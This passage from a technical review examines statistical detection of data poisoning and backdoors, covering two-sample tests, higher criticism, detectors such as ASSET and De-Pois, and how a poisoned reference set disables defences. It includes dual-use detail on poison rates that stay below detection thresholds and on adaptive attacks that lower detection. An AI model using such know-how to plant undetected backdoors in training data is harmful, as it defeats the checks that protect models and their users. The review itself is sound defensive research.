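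The required sample size N is proportional to 1/γ², where γ is the poisoning rate, because the poison shifts an average in proportion to γ, while chance variation in that average shrinks only as 1/√N. To detect the shift, the defender needs γ√N to exceed some constant, so halving the poisoning rate quadruples the data needed.

A general-purpose test can need on the order of 1/γ² examples even when the poison is easy to detect. With N examples in each sample, the two-sample KS test at a 5% false positive rate raises an alarm when the largest gap between the two cumulative curves exceeds about 1.36·√(2/N). If all the poison lies above the clean data, the true gap equals the poisoned fraction γ, which reaches the threshold when N is about 3.7/γ². If the poison sits at the median of the clean data, the gap is only γ/2, and N must be four times larger.

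| Poisoning rate | Known impossible values, 95% chance of seeing one | KS test, poison at one end | KS test, poison in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 1,500 | 5,900 |
| 1% | 300 | 37,000 | 150,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 3.7 million | 15 million |

The KS columns give the number of examples per sample at which the true gap equals the threshold. At that size, the test detects the poison more than half the time.

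The KS test is poor at detecting poison at one end of the distribution because it uses the same threshold everywhere. That threshold has to be high enough to allow for chance differences between clean samples in the middle, where the cumulative curves vary most. Chance differences are much smaller near the ends, so a gap there could be strong evidence of poison even if it is far below the threshold.

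### A fixed number of poisoned examples

If an attack needs only a fixed number m of poisoned examples in a dataset of N, the poisoning rate is m/N, and the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to (m/N)·√N, or m/√N. When m is well below √N, the poison's effect on any ordinary average is too small to distinguish from chance variation.

In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor. If a dataset of ten million documents contained those 250 and were compared with a clean reference of the same size, the KS threshold would correspond to an excess of about 6,100 documents. The 250 would produce at most about 4% of the gap needed for an alarm. The threshold grows with the square root of the dataset size, so with a hundred million documents it rises to about 19,000.

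A better test may not help. Suppose the defender can measure only one score per document, and the poisoned documents' scores follow the clean bell curve shifted up by one standard deviation. By the formula above, the false positive and false negative rates then sum to at least 0.96. At a 5% false positive rate, even a defender who knows both distributions exactly would detect the poisoning only about 6% of the time.

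However, the √N rule applies to features that are common in clean data. If a small fraction p of N clean documents has some feature, the number with that feature varies by about √(Np). When p is one in a million, ten million clean documents contain about 10 with the feature, give or take 3, so an extra 250 poisoned documents with it would be obvious. A small, fixed amount of poison can therefore remain detectable in a huge dataset if the defender tests for features that are rare in clean data.

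### Looking in the tail

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, analyse a test designed to do this. Their model is the same mixture, in which most scores follow the standard normal distribution and a small fraction γ follow a normal distribution with a higher mean μ. They were not studying data poisoning, and their examples include the early detection of a bioweapon from slightly raised symptom rates in a few places.

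The idea comes from a story the statistician John Tukey told his students about a young psychologist who runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results was itself surprisingly high, and called this "higher criticism". Donoho and Jin make this comparison at many significance levels instead of only 5%, and take the largest excess.

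To use it here, the defender first gives each document a p-value, the probability that a clean document would score at least as high. After sorting the p-values from smallest to largest, the defender computes

HC = max √N·(i/N − p(i)) / √(p(i)(1 − p(i)))

where p(i) is the i-th smallest p-value and the maximum runs over some fraction of the smallest ones. The numerator compares the share of documents with p-values up to p(i) with the share expected from clean data. The denominator scales the difference by its chance variation at that point, which the KS statistic does not do.

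Suppose the 250 poisoned documents all score just above 4. About 317 of the ten million clean documents also score above 4, with a standard deviation of 18. The poison raises the count to 567, an excess of 14 standard deviations. It raises the average score by only 0.0001, about a third of the average's standard deviation. If the defender has to estimate the clean count from a reference of the same size, the standard deviation for the count grows to 25, but the excess is still 10 standard deviations.

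Poison may be easiest to detect among scores above its own average. Donoho and Jin simulated a million scores and replaced 1,000 of them with scores averaging about 2.04. About 20,000 clean scores exceed a threshold near 2.04, and the expected excess from the poisoned scores is about 3.4 standard deviations. At twice that threshold, near 4.08, only about 23 clean scores and 21 poisoned ones remain, but the excess is more than 4 standard deviations. It is larger because clean scores become rare much faster than poisoned ones as the threshold rises.

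Donoho and Jin also describe exactly which poison is detectable as N grows. They write the poisoning rate as γ = N^(−β), with β between ½ and 1, so that there are fewer than √N poisoned examples. They write the shift as μ = √(2r ln N), with r below 1, so that typical poison scores less than the highest clean examples. Detection is possible when r is above a boundary, ρ(β):

ρ(β) = β − ½ for ½ < β ≤ ¾

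ρ(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))² for ¾ < β < 1

The two error rates of higher criticism go to zero above the boundary, even though the defender doesn't know γ or μ. Every test fails below it, even one designed with knowledge of both. Simpler tests do worse in parts of this range. Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of all the p-values, fails throughout it. A test that checks only the highest score does as well as higher criticism when there are fewer than N^¼ poisoned examples (56 among ten million), but needs stronger poison than higher criticism does when there are more.

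For 250 poisoned documents among ten million, β is 0.66 and the boundary lies at a shift of about 2.25 standard deviations. But this boundary is a limit for ever-larger datasets, and ten million documents are far too few to reach it. With a shift of 2.25, the expected excess of documents above any cut-off is less than 0.6 standard deviations of the clean count. With a shift of 3.5, about 17 poisoned documents would score above 5, compared with an expected 3 clean ones, and the attack would be visible. Donoho and Jin warn of this gap with an example on the detectable side of the boundary, where the expected signal from ten billion scores was 2.29, while clean data typically produces a maximum of about 2.50.

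Higher criticism also needs p-values that are accurate far into the tail, which are hard to get when the defender has only a sample of clean data. Donoho and Kipnis (2020), in *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables*, adapt it to two samples of counts, such as how often each word occurs in two collections of text. They test whether each word's occurrences split between the two collections like tosses of a fair coin, then combine the p-values with higher criticism. "Rare" in their model refers to the number of words that differ rather than the number of poisoned documents. For words with high counts, the boundary value of r is twice as high as when the clean frequencies are known, so the shift must be √2 times as large to be detected.

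Not knowing the clean frequencies weakens the test much more for words with low counts. Suppose a word occurs five times in the suspect text and never in the reference. If the defender knows that the word should occur once in a thousand collections of this size, five occurrences are overwhelming evidence. If the defender has only the reference, the p-value is 2 × (½)^5, or about 0.06. After a standard correction for testing 100,000 words, a word missing from the reference must occur 22 times to be significant. That is well below 250, so a new trigger word in every poisoned document would be easy to find this way if word occurrences were independent. The test would miss a trigger made of common words unless the defender also counted phrases.

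### Many categories, many features

Donoho and Kipnis note that tests designed for differences of any kind have little power when only a few categories differ. The reverse problem is poison spread thinly over a great many categories, and here theorists have worked out how much data a defender needs. Canonne reviews the results for distributions on k categories. The defender must accept data that match the clean distribution and reject data at a total variation distance of at least ε from it, which for poisoned data is ε = γ·TV(P0, Pb). Up to constant factors, the number of examples needed in the worst case is:

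- √k/ε² if the defender knows the clean distribution (identity testing)
- k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) + √k/ε² if the defender has only a clean sample (closeness testing)
- k/ε² to estimate the whole distribution to within ε.

With a million categories and ε = 10%, these formulas give about 100,000, 320,000 and 100 million. With ε = 1%, they give 10 million, 15 million and 10 billion. Using a sample instead of the known distribution matters mainly when ε is large compared with k^(−¼), which is about 3% here.

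A sample of 100,000 examples can test a distribution over a million categories, even though most of the categories never appear in it. The test can, for example, count coincidences, which are pairs of examples in the same category. If the clean distribution is uniform over k categories, two random examples coincide with probability 1/k. At distance ε from uniform, this probability is at least (1 + 4ε²)/k. There are about five billion pairs among 100,000 examples, so the expected number of coincidences in clean data is 5,000, with a standard deviation of about 71. If 20% of the data is poison spread evenly over half the categories, ε is 10% and the expected number of coincidences rises by 200, or 2.8 standard deviations. If the attacker put all the poison in one category, the test could detect a far smaller amount.

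For continuous measurements, Canonne points out that the problem is impossible without some assumption about the distributions, such as smoothness. English, Fukumizu and Suzuki (2026), in *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes*, give the best rate that any test can guarantee. With N examples of d features in each sample, the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect shrinks as

N^(−2s/(4s + d))

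where s measures the smoothness of the difference between the two densities, and the size of the difference is the square root of its integrated square. For a given kind of poison, this size is proportional to γ. With s = 2, a defender who wants to detect half as much poison needs about 5 times as much data with one feature, 23 times with ten features and 134 million times with a hundred. These are worst cases over all sufficiently smooth differences, and a particular attack may be much easier to find.

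The Wasserstein distance converges slowly when data has many features, which can make poison hard to detect. With ten features scaled between 0 and 1, and 10,000 examples, the sampling error is on the order of N^(−1/10), or 0.4. If 1% of the data is poison that lies an average distance of 1 from clean data, it adds at most 0.01 to the true distance. A permutation test accounts for the sampling error between clean samples, so the error doesn't cause more false alarms, but the test can easily miss the poison's contribution. The error is smaller for some datasets. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) shows that it can fall at very different rates as the sample grows, depending on the structure of the data.

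MMD has this problem too, even though its estimation error shrinks as 1/√N whatever the number of features. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) explains that a small error is of little use if the distance itself becomes even smaller. The paper also argues that many earlier experiments made the task easier as they added features, for example by shifting the mean of every feature by 1. It keeps the difficulty constant by holding the Kullback–Leibler divergence fixed, for instance by shifting only one feature and adding others that don't differ.

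In these fairer comparisons, the power of MMD fell as the number of features grew, at every kernel width tested. Setting the width to the median distance between examples gave the highest power for normal distributions, but larger widths did better for Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails. For independent normal features and a median width, one can work out that the squared MMD shrinks roughly as 1/d while its chance variation shrinks only as 1/√d, so the defender needs about √d/γ² examples. A small colour image has 3,072 values, which makes √d about 55, so a defender who doesn't know which value the attacker shifted would need about 55 times as much data as one who does.

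### Learned and combined kernels

No kernel can beat the limit of 1 − TV(P0^N, P1^N), but a poorly chosen one can do much worse. Defenders can try to avoid this by learning the kernel from data. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) builds a kernel from a neural network and trains it to maximise the power of the test. The network can learn which features matter and adapt to different regions of the data, whereas an ordinary kernel applies one width everywhere. Liu and colleagues show that classifier two-sample tests are a special case of their method, and report that deep kernels outperformed earlier tests on benchmark and real data. *Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests* (2026) similarly learns a projection of the data onto fewer dimensions before measuring the Wasserstein distance.

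The defender can't run the test on the data used to train the kernel, so training leaves less data for the test. This loss matters most when poison is rare. If the suspect dataset contains 250 poisoned documents and the defender splits it in half, about 125 are available to train the kernel and about 125 for the test.

Combining several fixed kernels avoids splitting the data. MMDAgg runs a test with each kernel and raises an alarm if any test statistic exceeds its cut-off, which is adjusted to control the overall false positive rate. According to *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023), MMDAgg comes within a very slowly growing factor of the best possible rate for smooth differences, even when their smoothness is unknown.

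Adding kernels to a test can reduce its power. In *DUAL*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2025) combined 20 kernels on a synthetic benchmark and found that some random subsets of five had higher power than the full set. In another experiment, they added a second kernel to a strong one. The candidate with the highest power on its own worked less well than a slightly weaker one that responded to different aspects of the data. A very different candidate with little power of its own did worse than both. Their method therefore learns a set of kernels that are both powerful and different from one another, but this requires splitting the data again.

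Another approach changes how much weight MMD gives to different kinds of variation. *Non-asymptotic two-sample kernel testing with the spectrally truncated normalized MMD* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that comparing average similarities alone can fall short of the best possible rate. The proposed remedy divides differences by the natural variability of the data, much as a t-test divides a difference in means by its standard error. A small shift can then count for more in a direction where clean examples hardly vary, which could help detect a faint but consistent trigger.

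The recent test by English and colleagues blends every reference example with every suspect example in unequal proportions, say 80 to 20, and adds random noise. It then repeats this with the proportions reversed. If the two samples come from the same distribution, swapping the proportions makes no difference. The test therefore measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of blends and uses shuffling to decide whether it is too large. This requires no trained network or data split. Combining several noise levels lets the test adapt to an unknown degree of smoothness, which in theory divides the effective sample size by √(ln ln N), or about 1.7 for ten million examples. In their experiments, the test matched or beat the leading kernel tests.

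## How well has comparison with clean data worked in experiments?

Several detectors that use trusted clean data have found more than 90% of the poisoned examples in image benchmarks. Most of them score individual examples rather than the whole dataset, and they have seldom been tested on datasets that contain no poison.

### Two-sample tests on altered images

The earliest experiments involved adversarial examples rather than poisoned training data. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a trained model misclassifies it. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan et al., 2017) compared adversarial images of handwritten digits with the originals. Both MMD and energy distance changed, often strongly, and a permutation test detected the altered images even in small samples.

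The MMD test was not effective against a better attack. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, gave the defender the same fairly easy task but created the adversarial images with their own attack. One set contained only natural images, and the other contained either only natural images or only adversarial ones. They concluded that statistical tests would need significant modification to detect adversarial examples. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) takes the opposite position, as its title indicates, and work on such tests continues in *USAD* (2026).

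Every image in the second set was adversarial, so the poisoning rate γ was effectively 100%. If the same images made up 1% of a training set, the MMD would be a hundred times smaller.

### Scoring examples against trusted data

A defender with a small trusted sample can try to enlarge it. *De-Pois* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) does this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces artificial examples and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. It trains one GAN on the trusted data and generates enough artificial examples to match the size of the original training set. It then trains a second GAN, based on the Wasserstein distance, on the trusted and artificial data together, and keeps only the critic, the network that scores examples. The critic serves as the function f in the definition of Wasserstein-1, here between real and generated data.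 De-Pois flags any suspect example that scores more than 1.96 standard deviations below the average for the enlarged clean set.

The critic learns how clean data differ from a generator's imitations. It never trains on the suspect data, and poison may differ from clean data in other ways.

Chen and colleagues tested De-Pois with a trusted sample equal to 20% of the training set and one poisoned example for every five clean ones. De-Pois classified 87% of examples correctly in a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, 93% in a label-flipping attack on a small dataset with two features, and 84% in an attack on house-price data. However, a filter that labeled every example clean would have been 83% accurate on this mix.

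The paper also reports recall, the share of positives that a detector finds, and F1, which combines recall with the share of the detector's positive labels that are correct. The figures for the clean-label and house-price attacks are consistent if "positive" means clean and the test data had the same mix of clean and poisoned examples. In that case, De-Pois caught about half the poisoned examples in the clean-label attack and discarded 6% of the clean data, but it caught only about one in eight poisoned examples in the house-price attack. Its F1 on house prices was 0.91, the same as it would have scored by labeling every example clean.

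On average, De-Pois's accuracy and F1 fell from about 0.9 to 0.7 as the trusted sample shrank from 5% to 0.5% of the training set. At 0.5%, the sample is 250 images for CIFAR-10 but about five houses for the house-price dataset.

*LAVA* (2023) computes a Wasserstein distance directly. It finds the way to move the training data onto a clean validation set with the least total movement, where the distance between two points depends on their labels as well as their inputs. This also shows how much each training point contributes to the total. For example, if the validation set is 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the training set is 0, 1, 2 and 10, the first three numbers stay where they are and the 10 moves to 3, so the 10 accounts for the whole average distance of 7/4. LAVA calculates how the distance would change if each point had slightly more weight, and the defender can start by inspecting the points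 that would increase it most.

A theorem links LAVA's distance to a model's performance on the validation data, but this is of limited help against backdoors because a backdoored model performs normally on clean validation data. A clean-label poison that lies close to clean images also adds little to the distance. LAVA needs the entire dataset at once, which limits its use on large datasets. *SAVA* (2024) instead solves the transport problem in batches and reports scaling to millions of examples without valuing them less accurately.

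*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to behave differently on clean and poisoned data. The defender needs a small clean "base set", which can be unlabelled. One training step pushes the network towards flat outputs on the base set, so that no class scores much higher than the others. The next step pushes it the opposite way on the suspect dataset. The two steps largely cancel out for clean examples in the suspect dataset, because they resemble the base set. Poisoned examples are affected mainly by the second step, so after many rounds they stand out by their high loss.

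If poison is rare, the second step acts almost entirely on clean examples. ASSET therefore trains a small classifier to distinguish each batch of suspect data from a batch of the base set, and applies the second step only to the examples that look most likely to be poisoned. This filter resembles a classifier two-sample test. In one test with a simple patch trigger and a poisoning rate of 5%, adding the filter raised the share of poison found from 39% to 99.5%.

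Pan and colleagues tested seven attacks on CIFAR-10 with a base set of 1,000 images and poisoning rates from 0.05% to 10%. ASSET found between 91% and 100% of the poisoned images. It wrongly flagged 1.5% of clean images on average and 8.1% in the worst case.

The most difficult attack was Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor that poisoned only 25 of the 50,000 images. ASSET found 23 of the 25 (92%). The best of seven rival methods found 12%, and the other six found none. ASSET also flagged about 170 clean images (0.34%), so roughly seven in eight of the images it flagged were clean. Discarding the flagged images cut the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 9.7% without reducing the model's accuracy.

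ASSET needs very little clean data. With a base set of ten images, it still found 98% of the patch-trigger poison at a 5% poisoning rate. A likely reason is that ASSET can learn what clean data look like from the clean majority of the suspect dataset, while De-Pois has to learn this from the trusted sample alone.

An attacker who knows the method can weaken it. Pan and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew everything about ASSET, including the base set, and altered the poisoned images to lower their loss. The detection rate fell to 61% for the patch trigger and 36% for Narcissus, where ASSET also flagged 18% of the clean images. When the attacker didn't know which network architecture the defender used, ASSET found at least 83% of the poison in every attack, though in one case it also flagged 47% of the clean data.

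Pan and colleagues also argue that a perfect detector must exist. They apply the limit for any test to a single example. If it is equally likely to be clean or poisoned, the lowest possible error rate for classifying it is

½(1 − TV(P0, Pb))

They reason that poisoned examples do not occur naturally, so the two distributions have disjoint support, meaning they never produce the same example. The total variation distance is then 1 and the lowest possible error rate is 0. The premise is reasonable for a pixel pattern that no ordinary photograph contains. It fails for flipped labels if the clean data already contain labelling mistakes, and for covert transfer if a clean source could have written the same answer about cooking. Even where the premise holds, it implies only that a perfect rule exists, not that a defender can learn it from 1,000 clean images.

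### A proof that effective attacks are detectable

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that any effective attack is detectable, and a detection procedure called the Conformal Separability Test.

The test relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the examples is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card affects which cards can follow.

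The defender chooses a score for how badly an input with a given label fits a dataset. The score could be based on the probability that a model trained on the dataset assigns to that label. The conformal p-value of a new example has the same formula as the permutation p-value, (b + 1)/(m + 1), but m is the number of other examples and b is how many of them fit at least as badly as the new one. If the new example is exchangeable with the others, its p-value is ε or lower with probability at most ε. The defender can calculate a p-value for every possible label of an input. The labels with p-values above ε form the prediction set, which contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − ε.

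To test an input, the defender compares its prediction sets under the two datasets:

1. For each label, calculate one p-value using the clean dataset and another using the suspect dataset.
2. Keep the smaller of the two.
3. Take the largest of these numbers over all labels.
4. Flag the input if the result is ε or lower, which means that no label belongs to both prediction sets.

Suppose the input is a stop sign with a sticky note. The clean dataset might give p-values of 0.60 for "stop" and 0.01 for "speed limit", while the poisoned dataset might give 0.02 for "stop" and 0.70 for "speed limit". The smaller p-value for each label is then 0.02 for "stop" and 0.01 for "speed limit". The larger of these two is 0.02, which is below ε = 0.05, so the test flags the image.

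The proof defines an attack as effective if it meets two conditions on an input with the trigger. With the clean dataset, the attacker's label must have a p-value below ε and lower than that of the original label. With the poisoned dataset, the attacker's label must have a p-value above ε, and every other label must have a p-value of at most ε. The clean prediction set therefore excludes the attacker's label and the poisoned one contains only that label, so the two sets cannot overlap.

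The proof then shows that such a result would be rare for independent datasets. If the two datasets are independent, and each is exchangeable together with the new example, both prediction sets contain the correct label with probability at least (1 − ε)². They therefore fail to overlap with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)², or 9.75% for ε = 0.05. An effective attack routinely produces sets that don't overlap, so the defender can reject independence.

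Both parts have problems. The definition of an effective attack already includes the separation that the theorem is supposed to prove. An attack can succeed in the ordinary sense, by making the model choose the attacker's label, without meeting this definition. This would happen if the clean dataset gave the attacker's label a p-value of 0.10 instead of one below 0.05. The theorem doesn't cover such attacks, so it doesn't conflict with proofs that some poisoning is undetectable.

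Rejecting independence also proves very little about poisoning. The attacker makes the poisoned dataset by altering the clean one, so the two are dependent however harmless the changes are. Even an exact copy would be dependent on the clean dataset, so the hypothesis that the test rejects is false without any poison. The proof also adds the same new random example to both datasets, which alone makes them dependent.

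A weaker guarantee holds without independence. Each prediction set misses the correct label with probability at most ε, so the chance that at least one set misses it is at most 2ε, or 10% instead of 9.75%. This bound limits false alarms on ordinary inputs when both datasets are clean. It doesn't limit missed attacks, although Esfandiari and colleagues present their theorem as a bound on missed detections. It also doesn't apply to inputs with a trigger, which are not exchangeable with clean data and can be unusual even for an unpoisoned model.

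Esfandiari and colleagues trained clean and poisoned models on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic sign images. The trigger was a 7×7-pixel patch on 32×32-pixel images. They ran the test on 500 ordinary images and 500 images with the trigger, none of which the models had seen in training. The results for ε = 0.05 follow.

| Poisoning rate | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: missed | CIFAR-10: false alarms | GTSRB: attack success | GTSRB: missed | GTSRB: false alarms |
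|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 90.2% | 0% | 1.0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.002% | 69.0% | 48.0% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 99.7% | 0.16% |
| 0.01% | 97.6% | 6.4% | 0% | 87.8% | 27.5% | 0.16% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 2.4% | 0.8% | 99.6% | 2.3% | 0% |
| 0.2% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 99.4% | 3.5% | 0% |
| 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 99.98% | 1.7% | 0% |

These rates are for test images, not datasets or training examples. The test misses few triggered images once the attack works well, as the definition of effectiveness would suggest. On CIFAR-10 it also flagged 9.8% of triggered images at a poisoning rate of zero. The two datasets were identical in that case, so the test flagged those images because they were strange, not because of any poison.

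The lowest poisoning rates understate how much poisoned data was used in training. A rate of 0.002% is one CIFAR-10 image, but the researchers chose new images to poison on every pass through the data, so 200 passes of training could include about 200 different poisoned images. An attacker who can only alter a fixed dataset could not change which images are poisoned between passes.

The score in these experiments is the entropy of the model's output, a measure of its uncertainty, divided by −s ln s, where s is the probability the model gives to the label. A higher score is supposed to mean a worse fit, but the formula as printed can give a likely label a higher score than an unlikely one. For example, if a model gives one label a probability of 99.9% and another 0.1%, the likely label scores 7.9 and the unlikely one 1.1. The experiments may have used a different formula from the printed one.

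They also tested Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack that targets one particular image without modifying it. They trained 100 pairs of clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 models at a poisoning rate of 1.1%, and the attack succeeded 35% of the time. With ε = 0.15, the test missed 9% of attacks and had a false positive rate of 3%. If the 9% refers to the successful attacks, that is three misses in 35, which is compatible with a true miss rate of about 2% to 23%.

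The test is difficult to use in practice because the defender must already have a clean dataset large enough to train a comparable model, and inputs that carry the attacker's trigger. For Witches' Brew, the defender has to test the one image the attacker chose. In all of these experiments, the suspect dataset was an altered version of the clean one, so comparing the two file by file would have revealed every altered image. Esfandiari and colleagues say they do not know how much clean data the test needs, and they suggest that later versions might need less, or none for some attacks.

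### High detection rates from easy comparisons

Two smaller studies report near-perfect or fully secure detection, but mainly because of how they set up the comparison. *DISTINÏCT* (Sameen and Hwang, 2022) uses the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the share of values that two sets have in common. Its faster version counts the values that appear in both the trusted and the incoming data, divides by the number of readings, and subtracts the result from one. The detector rejects a dataset if this distance exceeds a threshold for any chosen feature. The threshold is the average distance over all the datasets under test plus a margin based on the standard deviation.

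Sameen and Hwang tested the method on simulated readings from seven pollution sensors, using 11 readings per sensor at a time. To create poison, they replaced some readings with random numbers outside the range of the trusted data. A simple range check would catch all of these. Exact matching is also a poor measure of similarity for sensor readings, because it treats 41 as no closer than 4,000 to a trusted reading of 40. The two researchers describe the method as completely secure against adversarial attacks, but an attacker could resend the trusted readings when the true pollution levels were different, and the distance would be zero.

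ML-Filter, which Sanapala and Gondi (2024) describe in *Mitigating Gradient-Based Data Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, gets its thresholds from pairs of images in which one is an altered copy of the other. Sanapala and Gondi altered images of handwritten digits with three standard methods for creating adversarial examples and measured

1 − exp(−‖x − x′‖/σ)

between each original x and its altered copy x′, where σ sets the scale. The smallest and largest values became the lower and upper limits of a "poisoned" range. To check a new dataset, ML-Filter divides it into clusters of similar images, measures the same quantity between pairs of clusters, and declares the dataset poisoned if a value falls within the range.

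The two measurements have little to do with each other, because the difference between a picture of a 3 and a slightly altered copy can't be used to work out how far apart clusters of 3s and 7s should be. The range is also unclear. Its upper limit is 0.0000155, but Sanapala and Gondi give it a margin of error of 0.05, over 3,000 times as large. The detector flags only values inside the range, so it would pass a dataset whose clusters differ by more than the upper limit.

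Sanapala and Gondi report detection rates of 99.63% for known attacks and 98% for unknown ones. But every test dataset they list is poisoned, so these tests can't provide a false positive rate. Most of the test datasets contained changes of at most three millionths on the scale of pixel values. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels of brightness, so even on a scale from 0 to 1, its smallest step is over 1,000 times larger. Saving the images as ordinary files would therefore erase the changes, and the study does not show that training on the changed images harms a model.

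### False alarms on clean datasets

None of these studies tests its detector on a range of clean datasets to measure how often it raises a false alarm. The false positive rates for ASSET are the shares of clean images it wrongly flags within poisoned datasets. The 0% row for the Conformal Separability Test compares a dataset with itself, which is much easier than comparing two clean datasets from the same source. Models trained on two such datasets would differ slightly and sometimes disagree about an ordinary image.

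Even with a low false positive rate for individual examples, a filter can remove nearly all the poison from a dataset without giving clear evidence that the dataset was poisoned. At its false positive rate against Narcissus, ASSET would flag about 170 images in a clean dataset of 50,000. Chance alone would give this number a standard deviation of about 13, and retraining the network would probably add more variation. The 23 poisoned images ASSET found would raise the total to 193, less than two standard deviations above the number expected from a clean dataset.

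Measuring the false alarm rate for whole datasets would be practical at this scale. ASSET took about an hour per CIFAR-10 dataset on a single graphics card, including the time to train the initial model, so testing 100 clean datasets would take about 100 hours. If ASSET flagged none of them, the defender could be 95% confident that the false alarm rate was below about 3%.

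## What if the reference is itself poisoned or comes from another source?

A defender who has no guaranteed clean data needs a substitute reference. Pan and colleagues, for instance, suggest obtaining the small clean set that ASSET needs by manual inspection or automatic screening, but either could leave some poison in the set, which can make a test miss an attack. A reference collected elsewhere may differ from the suspect data for reasons unrelated to poisoning, and those differences cause false alarms.

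### The same poison in both datasets

Suppose an attacker has reached both datasets, and the reference contains the same poison at a rate γ′. It then follows the distribution R = (1 − γ′)P0 + γ′Pb. Subtracting this from P1 gives

P1 − R = (γ − γ′)(Pb − P0)

so for any distance built from averages,

D(R, P1) = |γ − γ′| D(P0, Pb)

In the road-sign example, 500 poisoned photographs among 50,000 raised the share of "speed limit" labels by 0.9 percentage points, and the test caught them over 99% of the time. If the reference also held 250 of the attacker's photographs, the expected gap would halve and the power would drop to about 66%. With 400, the power would be about 17%. With 500, the two distributions would be identical, and more data would not help. The poisoning rates also match when a defender sets aside a random part of the suspect dataset as the reference.

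The formula contains only the size of γ − γ′, so we can't tell from an alarm which dataset holds more poison. A clean dataset will also set off the test if the reference is poisoned.

Particle physicists have studied the same equations. Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017), in *Classification without labels*, wanted to distinguish two kinds of particle spray, but had only mixtures of the two to train on. They proved that the best classifier for telling two mixtures apart is also the best for telling the pure classes apart, as long as the proportions differ. (*Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) calls a closely related setup a "mutual contamination model" and notes its use for mislabelled data.) Applied to poisoning, if L is the ratio of an example's probability under Pb to its probability under P0, then its ratio under P1 and R is

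(γL + 1 − γ) / (γ′L + 1 − γ′)

This ratio rises with L whenever γ is larger than γ′, so ranking examples by suspicion still gives the right order. But the ratio never exceeds γ/γ′. At rates of 1% and 0.5%, a value that only poison can take is twice as common in the suspect data as in the reference. With a clean reference, a single occurrence of that value would prove that the suspect data contained poison. In simulations by Metodiev and colleagues, classifiers trained on mixtures came close to the ideal only when they had plenty of data and the mixtures' proportions were far apart.

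### A few bad examples can disable a defence

According to the formula, a slightly contaminated reference does limited harm. If 5% of the suspect data and 1% of the reference are poisoned, the distance shrinks by only a fifth. Many practical defences are much more fragile, because they do more with their clean examples than compare averages. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) added poisoned examples to the clean "base set" that five such defences rely on.

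| Defence | Poison in the base set | Measure | Clean base set | Contaminated base set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector (finds poisoned images) | 1 of 100 | Share of poison found | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD (finds backdoored models) | 10 of 1,000 | AUC, where 50% is chance | 99.92% | 62.78% |
| Neural Cleanse (removes backdoors) | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success afterwards | 18.83% | 62.67% |
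| I-BAU (removes backdoors) | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success afterwards | 12.58% | 81.82% |
| MW-Net (trains despite wrong labels) | 20 of 100 | Model accuracy | 91.18% | 81.84% |

A single poisoned image among 100 made the frequency detector perform far worse than random flagging. I-BAU and Neural Cleanse paste a trigger onto some base-set images and retrain the model to ignore it. Zeng and colleagues think I-BAU is more sensitive to poison because it uses fewer such images, so a few poisoned images can outweigh them. They say performance collapses when less than 1% of the base set is poisoned, but only the I-BAU test used strictly less than 1%. MW-Net tolerated far more, losing about nine points of accuracy when a fifth of its base set was mislabelled.

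People checking the base set by hand would probably catch most mislabeled poisons but few clean-label ones. In the same paper, Zeng and colleagues prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 10% poison from a different attack, and had three annotators examine each set. The 48 annotators caught about 92% of images with flipped labels and 89% of those with both a trigger and a wrong label, but missed over 86% of clean-label poisons. They also rejected about 9% of the clean images. At those rates, inspection would reduce 10% poison to roughly 1.3% for attacks that combine a trigger with a wrong label, which is still more than the 0.8% that disabled I-BAU. For clean-label attacks, it would leave about 9.5%.

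Automatic screening did no better. Zeng and colleagues tried five methods that score how unusual each image is, and several did worse than random selection on some attacks. One method reconstructs a typical member of each class from the trained model, then picks the images closest to it. Against the clean-label backdoor Narcissus, all 100 images it picked from the attacked class were poisoned, although only 10% of the images in that class were.

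### Sifting out a clean subset

Meta-Sift, the method Zeng and colleagues propose, relies on the fact that a model trained only on clean data tends to do badly on poisoned examples. It therefore looks for a way to split the dataset so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. Trying every split is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 instead:

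1. Train a model on the whole dataset for one pass, with every weight equal to 1.
2. On a second pass, train a small network to set the weights from each image's loss, giving low weights to images that the model predicts badly.
3. Repeat with different random seeds, usually five in all.
4. Score randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copies of the images, and average each image's weights.
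5. Keep the images with the highest weights in each class.

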